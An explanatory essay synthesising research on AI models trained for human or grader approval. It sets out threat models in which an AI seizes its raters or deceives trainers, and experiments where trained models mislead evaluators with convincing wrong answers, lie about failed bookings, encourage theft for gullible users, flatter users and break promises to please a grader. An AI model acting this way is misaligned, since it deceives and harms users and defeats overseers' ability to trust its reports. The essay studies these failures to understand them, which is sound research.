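A prior about people in general still has to be fitted to one person. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do this by watching. In a simulated household, a model sees three unlabelled episodes of someone's behaviour across various rooms and tasks. It then gets a vague instruction in a new room, such as to prepare an apple, and has to work out which of the person's habits applies. The benchmark has 290 possible preferences, which cover where things go, how to handle them, and the order of tasks.

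The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which received an exact written record of each episode. The first two rows measure knowledge and the other three measure action. Plan errors are the number of steps that must be added, removed or changed to match the right plan, which averages about 16 steps for the first kind of preference and 36 for the second.

| | Where things go | Order of tasks |
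|---|---|---|
| Preference identified without demonstrations | 82% | 19% |
| Preference identified with three demonstrations | 92% | 78% |
| Plan errors, planning directly from demonstrations | 6.1 | 21.9 |
| Plan errors, stating the preference first | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| Plan errors when told the preference | 0.1 | 9.8 |

The model's information about where things go came mostly from the prior, and its information about the order of tasks mostly from watching. The 82% also suggests that many of the supposedly personal preferences in the benchmark are what most people would choose anyway, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge. Observation would add more for a person with odder habits. Models that had to work from video did much worse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 58% of preferences with demonstrations and 23% without. The household was simulated and the researchers had defined the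 preferences, so even the best figures may not carry over to real homes.

The gap between the third and fourth rows comes from the model's failure to use knowledge it already had. The demonstrations were the same in both conditions, but the model made far fewer mistakes when it had to write down the preference before planning. Xu and colleagues found that much of this gain came from just telling the model to think about the person's preferences. Gemini often went straight to the knife after being shown someone who always washed fruit before cutting it. It was much more likely to turn on the tap if it first wrote that the person goes to the sink.

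## Why predicting the rater can replace learning the goal

An agent that watches people learns how they judge as well as what they want. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions about its owner's documents, and she approves or rejects each answer. On 970 questions, she approves the true answer. The other 30 are about documents that she can't open and whose contents would surprise her, so she would reject the true answer and approve a false one that fits her expectations. An assistant that serves her goal by always telling the truth earns 970 approvals, while one that gives whatever answer it predicts she will approve earns 1,000.

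To get the extra 30, the assistant has to know beforehand where she will go wrong. If it sees only its own answers and her ratings, the 30 rejections look like noise, as if she pressed the wrong button 3% of the time. It could memorise them, but that would not help with the next 1,000 questions. If it also sees which documents she opens and what she expects to find in them, it can predict her errors and get better ratings by telling her what she expects. Her ratings are the same in both cases, so the advantage comes entirely from observation.

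A little observation may not be enough for the assistant to gain from false answers. Suppose she can't open 100 of the documents, and the assistant knows this but doesn't know what she expects to find in them. She will reject the true answer to 30 of those 100 questions, so as far as the assistant can tell, a true answer to any of them is still more likely to be approved. It gains from a false answer only where it thinks she is more likely than not to be wrong. If it can identify 32 questions that include 28 of her 30 errors, it gets the most approvals, 994 in total, by answering those 32 falsely and the rest truthfully.

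As with the rooms rated from the doorway, a model of the rater fits the ratings better. A learner that treats the errors as 3% noise leaves 194 bits of the 1,000 ratings unexplained, while a model that predicts every error leaves none. Wentworth hopes that ratings will be too noisy to reveal how raters produce them. That hope is therefore harder to maintain when the agent can watch the raters.

The assistant can have an accurate model of the rater without acting on it. For example, it might know which true answers its owner will reject and give them anyway.

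### From predicting ratings to pursuing them

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023) is a written dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth about whether training an AI on human ratings leads it to predict the raters instead of learning their goal. They discuss Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best explanation of their ratings will predict the errors too. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI that perfectly maximised such ratings would kill the raters. Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be so dangerous.

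Wentworth replies that a small error everywhere would be harmless, but ratings are wildly wrong in some situations. Even when people rate their own happiness, their ratings during an activity don't closely match what they predict beforehand or remember afterwards. In one of Wentworth's examples, queues take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of the memory of it. A park that maximised visitors' later ratings would have too little reason to shorten the queues.

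The rest of Wentworth's argument has four steps:

1. A capable AI will probably have a concept of what people want, and another of the process that produces ratings.
2. Whenever the two differ in training, the AI gets more reward by pursuing good ratings.
3. Training therefore strengthens plans that aim at good ratings.
4. After training, the AI has more power and more options, so it can raise ratings in ways that have nothing to do with what people want.

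In the document example, the 30 extra approvals are the reward in step 2. The AI's behavior in step 4 depends on how it represents the rating process. If it represents the process as a person looking at snapshots of the world, it might perfect whatever the camera captures and neglect everything else. If it represents the actual raters, it might lock them into suits that make their fingers press the thumbs-up button. If it represents the record in the software, it might fill the database with thumbs-up.

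Tyre points out that raters would heavily penalise such plans if the AI tried them in a training simulation. Wentworth answers that an AI with a detailed model of its training would know that the real raters were outside the simulation. It would leave the simulated people alone because the real raters would otherwise give it a bad score. By the same reasoning, it would seize the real raters once it could. The AI wouldn't need to plan ahead or intend any deception during training.

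Tyre's next objection is that an AI could learn a simple aim, such as "don't hurt the humans", early in training, before it has a detailed model of the rating process. By the time it understands how raters work, it may want to keep this aim. It might then give the raters what they want during training so that further training doesn't change its aims. Tyre admits this scenario is bizarre, since the AI would be deceiving its trainers partly to protect a good aim.

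Tyre also asks how far an AI would generalise. If raters penalise stabbing, shooting and freezing people, Tyre's hope depends on the AI generalising to something like "don't violate people's bodies". An AI that generalised less might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but fail to learn the same about birch-handled ones. An AI might also generalise too far and conclude that all these cases are about what raters penalise, in which case the training would no longer protect people.

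Wentworth replies that an AI can keep a fixed urge not to hurt people without any model of the raters, but thinks that a general intelligence is general mainly because it plans with concepts. If so, its aims will tend to follow whichever concept best explains its rewards. Tyre isn't sure, because GPT-4 was already fairly general and seemed closer to a pile of overlapping habits. Wentworth accepts that the outcome depends partly on how AI develops, since a system that became powerful while barely general enough to improve itself might keep more of its early urges.

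Tyre tentatively accepts the argument as a good guess, but expects the future to be strange in ways that neither of them predicted. The third step is the weakest, because a difference in reward gives training something to favour but doesn't show how quickly training will displace what the AI has already learned.

A 2026 essay, *Physics of RL*, models this step mathematically. In the model, an AI can approach each task either by reasoning about what will earn reward or by using habits specific to that task. The AI uses an approach more often when it earns more reward, and gets better at it with practice. On a single task, reasoning about reward can win because it works better at the start or because it improves faster. If what the AI learns about reward carries over between tasks at least as well as its habits do, adding more varied tasks makes reasoning about reward more likely to win, even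 if it starts out very rare.

This suggests that Tyre's simpler aims could start with an advantage and still lose. But the model assumes that reasoning about reward makes an AI more skilled on average, and it treats the two approaches as entirely separate, which the essay calls unrealistic. Either approach could in principle reach perfect performance, so the model doesn't imply that training must produce an AI that seeks reward.

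There is now direct evidence that training can push a model toward following its rater instead of the goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that when versions of OpenAI's o3 believed their grader rewarded one thing and users or developers wanted the opposite, versions from later in training sided with the grader more often.

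An agent that pursues ratings might still do some good by accident. A commenter on the dialogue describes a theorem about ratings that equal the true value plus an error. If the error is independent of the true value, and extremely high true values are more common than extremely large errors, then selecting for ever higher ratings also selects for ever higher true value. Another commenter objects that errors are unlikely to be independent. They aren't in the document example, because the owner makes errors exactly where the truth would surprise her.

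Tyre and Wentworth agree that the problem would mostly disappear if raters were omniscient. Both assistants would then earn 1,000 approvals, so training would favour neither the one that predicts the rater nor the other. But Wentworth notes that an AI that wanted good ratings might still behave differently after training.

### Steering what one learns

An agent could instead treat ratings and behaviour as evidence about a goal and pursue that goal, as in IRL and assistance games. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argues that this doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to manipulate people. The agent pursues whatever it learns that people want, so it would do better if it learned they wanted something easy. If it assumes people are perfectly rational but can manipulate them, it could make someone confirm that an easy goal is the right one. Armstrong thinks modelling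 human biases wouldn't solve this, because the agent could also influence what it counts as a bias.

Two critics reply in the comments: Paul Christiano, whose 2017 work with colleagues used comparisons of clips to train agents, and a user who writes as jessicata. They point out that in the usual Bayesian model, a person's goal is fixed before the agent acts, and her answers are only evidence about it. An agent can expect an answer to make it more certain, but not to move its beliefs in a direction it has chosen. If the agent knows that it caused the answer, it learns nothing about the goal from it.

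In jessicata's example, an AI assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin. Giving them heroin is worth 5 if they like it and −5 if they don't, while not giving it is worth 0. The AI expects them to report their taste correctly 80% of the time, whether or not it has given them the drug. A "yes" would raise its probability to 73% and a "no" would lower it to 14%. These average 40% when weighted by how likely each answer is, so giving heroin has an expected value of −1 and the AI doesn't do it.

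Suppose everyone who receives heroin says yes, whatever they thought of it before. The table shows how three AIs would evaluate giving someone the drug.

| How the AI is built | Chance of a "yes" it expects | Its belief after a "yes" | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, unaware of the drug's effect on answers | 44% | 73% | −1 |
| One model, aware of the effect | 100% | 40% | −1 |
| An aware model for predicting answers, an unaware one for interpreting them | 100% | 73% | +2.3 |

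Only the AI with two models gives the person heroin, because it can use one model to predict an answer that it will misinterpret with the other. jessicata suggests that Armstrong has such a design in mind and says that nobody, as far as jessicata knows, has proposed it as a good way to learn human values. Christiano argues that even a badly mistaken agent won't manipulate people if it uses one model throughout. An agent that knows it influences their answers learns nothing from the ones it causes, and an agent that doesn't know has no reason to influence them.

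Armstrong denies that this is the design he means, although he describes one model that predicts behaviour and another that derives preferences from it. In his version of the example, the AI assumes that people always choose what is best for them. It correctly predicts that someone forced to take heroin will want more, and concludes that people like heroin when someone forces it on them. The AI has this wrong belief before it acts, so it doesn't need to steer its beliefs. The critics' reply doesn't prevent this, because the AI's model of human choice is wrong and correct predictions of behaviour don't reveal the mistake.

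The critics are therefore right about manipulation if the goal is fixed before the agent first acts and the agent uses a single model both to predict and to interpret what people do. But Armstrong is right if the designers use a rule that lets the agent's actions determine the goal, such as "whatever the owner says she wants is the goal". Christiano accepts that specifying how people's behaviour relates to their preferences is very difficult, and is sceptical that anyone will manage it. Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubts that people have well-defined values at all. If they don't, it is unclear what the critics' agent should treat as fixed.

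In 2020 Armstrong returned to the problem with a more precise account, which *Learning and manipulating learning* summarises. A learning process is *unriggable* if no action can change the agent's expected reward function. Suppose a tossed coin determines which of two goals the agent should pursue. Looking at the coin tells the agent which goal to pursue, but doesn't change the expected reward function, because each goal has a 50% chance before the agent looks. If the agent can instead turn the coin to heads, it can give one goal a 100% chance, so the process is riggable.

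An AI can also rig some processes that look sensible. Suppose it has to find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking one of two guards, one of whom always lies. It could first work out which guard is honest, then ask that guard and accept the answer. But if it can tell that the honest guard will probably say "cake", and death is easier to provide, it does better by never asking or by forcing the guard to say "death". The essay suggests using the answer the honest guard would have given if the AI had asked immediately, because the AI can't change that answer by pressuring the guard later.

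Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any riggable learning process, there is some assignment of goals to what the agent learns under which its best policy gives up reward with certainty, whichever goal is the true one. For example, suppose a robot can furnish a house in a way that is worth 2 if the owner wants quiet and 10 if she wants light. If asked, she'll say quiet. The robot can make her say light, but doing so lowers the house's value by 1 under either goal. Its best policy is still to do this, because it then scores 9 instead of 2.

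An unriggable process can still learn the wrong goal. A critical comment on the essay describes an agent that is certain from the start that its goal is to make its teacher smile. No action can change that goal, so the process is unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. Preventing the agent from choosing its goal only helps if the designers have also connected its learning to the right facts.

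### Interpreting ratings through the rater's beliefs

Knowledge of the rater can help with that connection. Lang and colleagues suppose that a rater sees only part of what happened and compares what she believes happened. Let $o$ be what she saw, $B(s \mid o)$ the probability she gives to a course of events $s$, and $G(s)$ the total reward that $s$ really has for her. She then chooses as if $o$ were worth

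$$V(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s),$$

and her comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula with $V$ in place of the true totals.

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the user saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it trains the agent to maximise how good its behaviour looks to her. In the example of the software assistant that hides error messages, a successful installation always leaves a message in the log, so an empty log means the assistant either skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose skipping it is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If the user thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, she values an empty log at −0.6. Hiding a failure then makes the result look 4.4 better to her, although it is 1 worse. Hiding makes the result look worse only if she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 83%.

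Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which the user finds annoying. If she assumes that an empty log means the assistant did nothing, it learns to turn on the logging anyway. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification* and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They call the other problem *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent gets better ratings by making the rater overestimate its results more. They prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and maximising appearances leads to a worse policy than maximising true reward, the agent does at least one of the two.

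If the training system knows $B$, it can look for reward functions that explain the user's choices given what she believed. Lang and colleagues tested this on simulated users in four settings, two for each example. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while the version that modelled the user's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the ratings had not ruled out other reward functions.

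The remaining ambiguity comes from differences that the user never sees. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide any errors. The system can infer only the average value of the two cases from her comparisons. If she considers them equally likely, a value of 5 for each fits her choices as well as 0 for success without hiding and 10 for success with it. If the system settled on 0 and 10, the assistant would learn to hide errors even though the system had modelled her beliefs perfectly. Lang and colleagues construct a case where some of the reward functions that fit the human's choices lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF. They also prove that when no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values.

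A list of probabilities for every possible course of events would be impossibly long, and people don't think that way. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. Let $R_\omega$ be the value the rater places on feature $\omega$, $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ how strongly she believes it to be present in what she saw, and $\lambda_\omega(s)$ how strongly it really is present. Then

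$$\text{rating}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega, \qquad G(s) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(s)\,R_\omega.$$

The system uses the ratings and the rater's beliefs to find the values $R_\omega$, then applies those values to the real features. For example, in an early experiment that Lang and Forré cite, raters praised a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. Given the raters' beliefs, a system could attribute the praise to grasping and reward actual grasping.

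One of their examples shows when this can work. Suppose a rater misses a security flaw in a program and gives it a 2 because it looks valid and has no other features she cares about. If she never notices a flaw in any program, her ratings fit any value for security flaws, including a high positive one. But if she notices a flaw in another valid program and gives it −3, the system can work out that validity is worth 2 and a flaw −5. It can then correct the first program's value from 2 to −3, even though she still hasn't found its flaw.

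Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the real features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of the features the rater believed she saw on various occasions. For this to hold, she must notice each kind of possible problem at least sometimes, but not every time. Prior knowledge can make up for some missing ratings. For example, a system that knows how the values of two features are related can learn both from ratings that reveal only one. But the method can't recover the value of something the rater never notices and the system knows nothing about.

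Developers also have to supply the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré propose using two versions of a large pretrained model, one that represents what really happened and another that represents what the rater thinks happened. The second could be an earlier, less capable checkpoint of the first, or the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator. Developers would fit a linear probe to the ratings using the second version's activations, then apply it to the first version's activations to estimate the real value.

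Nobody had tested this proposal when Lang and Forré made it, and they call constructing the second version the most speculative part. A model that imitates a person's mistakes in its answers may still represent the truth internally, and the probe would then attribute the ratings to features the rater never noticed. The proposal is simpler if the rater lacks only information, not skill. The same model can then serve as both versions, but while the probe is learning from her ratings, the model must see only what she saw.

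In the document example, such a system would know which files the owner can't open and what she expects to find in them. If it treated her ratings as evidence about her goal, it could infer from the 30 rejections that she wants true answers but mistook these 30 for false ones. An assistant trained on the corrected values would then get more reward for telling the truth. But an assistant trained to maximise her approval could use the same knowledge to choose 30 false answers. Decoupled approval wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't correct what the rater believes.

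## Experiments on models trained for human approval

An assistant that gives its owner the 30 false answers she expects may have inferred which documents she can't open, or it may have no concept of her at all. Training strengthens whatever earns approval, so a model can learn habits that please raters, such as a confident tone, even if it has no concept of a rater.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes *reward-hacking*, which is earning high reward by doing something the designers didn't intend, from *reward-seeking*, which is reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it. The racing boat that circled in a lagoon hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. A model that refrains from cheating on a programming test because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward, even though it behaves as its designers wanted.

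Behaviour alone therefore seldom shows whether a model is using knowledge of its rater. To find out, an experimenter has to change the model's knowledge or beliefs about the rater while keeping the task the same. If the model's answers then change, it is using that knowledge.

### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model for approval affects human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The evaluators, 35 readers and ten programmers, had relevant experience and earned more for correct verdicts.

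For question answering, Wen and colleagues trained a model on the predictions of two different reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind, and the other on data from ChatbotArena, a site where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest of each problem's official tests (34 on average). This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

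In all three cases, training raised approval but barely changed how often the model was right.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, ChatbotArena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

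With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. In programming, nearly all of the extra errors were wrong programs that people approved. If correctness stayed the same, the increases in approval and in errors imply that the share of all programs wrongly approved rose by about 14 percentage points, while the share wrongly rejected hardly changed. By the same calculation, people judging the task-specific model also rejected more right answers than before, so training had made both its right and wrong answers harder to judge.

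The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they weren't being lazy. But the trained model's false arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58% of the official tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

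Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness and had people judge their answers to a sample of 160 problems. This time the models became more accurate. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. So the models became misleading because the imperfect rewards differed from correctness, not because reinforcement learning always has this effect.

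None of this requires the model to know anything about its evaluators. The programming model was trained using only the two easiest tests, with no human evaluators. A program that handles small inputs but fails on large ones passes those tests, and it will also seem correct to a person who tries only small inputs. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write, but selection by the tests used in training explains the result just as well. A more informative experiment would be to tell the model that a particular evaluator always tries large inputs and see whether it writes a different program.

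They also tried to detect the model's wrong programs with a probe on its activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected the flawed programs of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the model trained for approval, the probe did little better than guessing. The model may not have represented its wrong programs as deceptive, but a probe can fail for many other reasons.

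Both models had seven billion parameters and were far weaker than models from 2026. The study is good evidence that ordinary training can select for convincing errors, but it can't show how often a stronger model would make them.

### Two vulnerable users in a hundred

Developers can also train a model on its users' thumbs-ups, which are free and come with a lot of information about the person giving them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model does with that information. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated each conversation. Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the assistant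 on both, and repeated the process with the retrained assistant.

In one setting, the assistant tries to book a ticket and its booking tool fails. Users can't see the failure and tend to give a bad rating when told about it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Like the software assistant that hid its error messages, it exploited something no user could see, so it didn't need to tell users apart.

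In the therapy setting, users describe a problem such as gambling, drinking or a temptation to steal. Most of them rate sensible advice highly, but some are *gameable*, meaning that they reward the assistant for encouraging the behavior. Each message comes with a short profile of the user. The profiles of gameable users suggest that they are gullible or depend too much on the chatbot, while the others' profiles suggest that they make their own decisions.

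Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In an example from a model trained only on gameable users, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considers taking medicine from work to sell. The assistant calls the plan clever and advises her how to keep the inventory looking right.

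Suppose resistant users rate good advice at 7 and encouragement at 2, while gameable users rate them at 4 and 9. Choosing encouragement over good advice then gains five points with a gameable user and loses five with a resistant one, so it raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable and the assistant can't tell which, it does best by giving everyone good advice, for an average rating of 6.94. If side observation lets it recognise the gameable users, it can raise the average to 7.04 by encouraging them, a gain of 0.1 points. At 2%, a cue has to be 49 times as common among gameable users as among resistant ones before a user who shows it is as likely to be gameable as not. If half of all users were gameable, even a cue slightly more common among gameable users would be enough to favour encouragement.

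Williams and colleagues varied the cues to find out which ones the assistant could use. In these tests, half of the users were gameable.

| Difference between the two kinds of user | Result |
|---|---|
| Profile suggests gullibility or independence | Assistant learns to target gameable users |
| No profile, but the opening message gives clear hints | Learns faster than with the profile |
| No profile, and the hints are hard to spot | Struggles after one message, succeeds after two |
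| Identical opening messages | Harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |
| Profile shows a liking for red or for blue | Learns faster than with the gullibility profile |

When the opening messages were identical, the assistant could learn about a user only from what the user said next. Its rates of harmful behavior with each group imply that, in a very short conversation, it learned at least 0.23 bits out of a possible 1 bit about which kind of user it was talking to.

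The colour test also shows that an assistant's knowledge of a rater can be shallow. In the simulation, people who liked red were gameable and people who liked blue were not. This link has no psychological basis, so the assistant must have learned only which users reward which answers, without drawing on an understanding of people. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling a user gullible may even have slowed the learning, because a safety-trained model is more careful with users described that way.

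So the assistant did use information about its raters, as it gave different advice to otherwise identical users with different traits. It is less clear whether it also reasoned about exploiting them. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and only rarely gave an openly harmful motive. Sometimes it proposed to deceive people for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". They warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so we can't tell from these passages what the model was aiming at.

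The users were simulated, and their designers decided which ones would reward bad advice, so the study can't show how many real people would do so. The 2% result weakens this objection, because the assistant can learn to target such users even when they are a small minority. Larger models didn't avoid the problem. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful when Williams and colleagues trained them on gameable feedback.

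They point out that paid annotators are harder to target. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general, as the models in Wen and colleagues' study did. This protection disappears when annotators talk to the model themselves, because the model can then learn something about them from the conversation.

### Attempts to prevent the targeting

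Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was.

Those tests were poor at finding the problem. A model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same on them as the original model because the test questions didn't include the profiles that triggered the harmful advice. To find the behaviour, a tester would need to know which cues to include.

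The experiments also used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to read each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. Different versions of this filter used a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, or the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy setting, it removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the assistant could still learn to be consistently harmful from the borderline ones that remained.

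In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings. It learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filtering model could see the failed booking and was instructed to treat hiding an error as deception, but it still missed many of these nudges. A second judge who sees more than the user can catch a false statement fairly easily, but a doubt about the weather may be honest, so the judge would have to work out why the assistant raised it.

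The cue experiments suggest that withholding the profile instead wouldn't be enough, because two messages from a user could replace it. Withholding it would also deprive the assistant of information it needs to help people according to their own goals.

### Flattery from profiles and long conversations

Chatbots now often keep a memory of each user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether this makes them more flattering. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions. Each student sent an average of 90 messages, and the average conversation was about 34,000 tokens long. Jain and colleagues then asked five models for personal advice, with and without material from these conversations, and had a language model judge how much each reply flattered or agreed with the user.

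They compared replies given without context to replies given with one of three kinds of context: an invented conversation unrelated to the participant, the participant's real conversation, or a short memory profile of the participant. The table shows the changes they report in their summary of the results.

| Model | Context | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Memory profile | +45% |
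| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Invented conversation | +9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Memory profile | +33% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | Memory profile | +16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Real conversation | +25% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Invented conversation | +15% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Memory profile | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | Real conversation or memory profile | No significant change |

The invented conversations are the most useful control because they contain no information about the participant. Llama 4 Scout still became more agreeable when given them, so more than half of the effect of a real conversation on that model may have come from having any conversation in its context. This explanation works less well for Gemini, where the profile had five times the effect of the invented conversation. A profile is also much shorter than two weeks of messages, so its effect probably isn't due to length. It may make a model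 more agreeable because it makes the facts about the user hard to overlook.

Jain and colleagues also studied a subtler kind of flattery, in which a model explains political topics from the user's own point of view. Here the participants rated the explanations themselves, after judging whether the model had correctly inferred their politics from the conversation. GPT 4.1 Mini was at least roughly correct for 71% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. The explanations moved towards the user's views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model had inferred those views correctly.

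This result is better evidence that the models used knowledge of the person, because a longer conversation alone made no difference. But the models weren't trained on the participants' ratings, so the study can't show that they adapted to win approval. Adopting someone's point of view can also help them. A conservative student may want to know how a policy looks to conservatives, and the answer is flattery only if it leaves out something the student needs to hear. The advice results are harder to excuse, since a person's profile seldom makes their behaviour more defensible.

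GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change, so a model can have a profile of its user without flattering them more. With 38 participants, the study could have missed a small effect, and it doesn't show what made GPT 5.1 different.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT far too agreeable. *Reinforcement Learning 101*, an introduction for people who buy and build on such systems, reports that the model confirmed wrong answers, repeated users' positions back to them whether or not they were accurate, and opened its replies with praise. The article attributes this to a training process that couldn't distinguish "agreeable" from "helpful". Training that selected for agreeable answers would explain most of this behaviour, because a model can praise everyone without knowing anything about them and can repeat a user's position just by reading the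 message. The episode shows that such a fault can reach the public, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT had learned to predict individual users.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Williams and colleagues changed the rater and let the model find out about the change. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and changed only the model's beliefs about what earns reward. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. The rater here is a *grader*, an automated process that scores the model's work, so the experiment is about reward in general and not only human approval.

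Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models tend to treat such prompts as tests. In one trial, GPT-5.5 interpreted the conflict between grader and user this way and wrote the code the user would want. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A model that sides with the user in such a test may therefore also be seeking reward.

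Højmark and colleagues instead trained the model on invented documents, written like academic papers, news articles and textbooks, that took the grader's preferences for granted. One copy of the model read that graders reward a certain way of writing a loop in code, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer another. A second copy read the reverse. If $f$ is one of the two styles and $\neg f$ the other, $G$ is the grader and $D$ the opposing party, the measure is

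$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

This is how often the model uses style $f$ when it believes the grader likes it, minus how often it uses $f$ when it believes the other party likes it. Testing a single copy of the model would show very little. It might use $f$ more often after reading the documents only because they mentioned $f$, or because it had concluded that users would like $f$ too. Both copies read about both styles, so these effects should largely cancel.

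The gap tended to grow during training when averaged across 14 coding evaluations, though much more clearly on some than on others. Gaps that didn't involve the grader, including those between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, stayed comparatively flat. That makes it unlikely that later versions were just better at absorbing documents or more obedient to any authority.

In a second experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but the task then turned out to require it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

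| Broken promises | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When both versions believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one. A developer who tested only under that condition would conclude that training had made the model more honest. Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise slightly more often than it did after reading that finishing the task earns reward. This belief may have changed its behavior so little because the model already assumed that its graders reward finishing the task. The result also held on another test of honesty, in which the model suffers for refusing to falsify reports to a regulator.

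The documents gave the model information about the rater outside the reward signal, and reading them was enough to change whether it kept a promise. The earlier reinforcement learning seems to have determined how the model used this information, since the early version read the same kind of material and responded much less. This suggests that training on reward can make a model more inclined to act on what it later learns about its rater.

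To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose inclinations they already knew. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each copy's largest gap favoured the party it had been trained to please. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained another copy to cheat on programming tests, which raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had taken to cheating less thoroughly.

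The figures come from intermediate versions of o3 that had not yet had safety training, so they don't describe the model OpenAI released. The measure also doesn't show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues cite signs of similar tendencies in newer models. Early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work to suit. A monitor of the model's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled. Awareness is weaker evidence than a grader gap, because a model can think about its grader and still do what the user asked.

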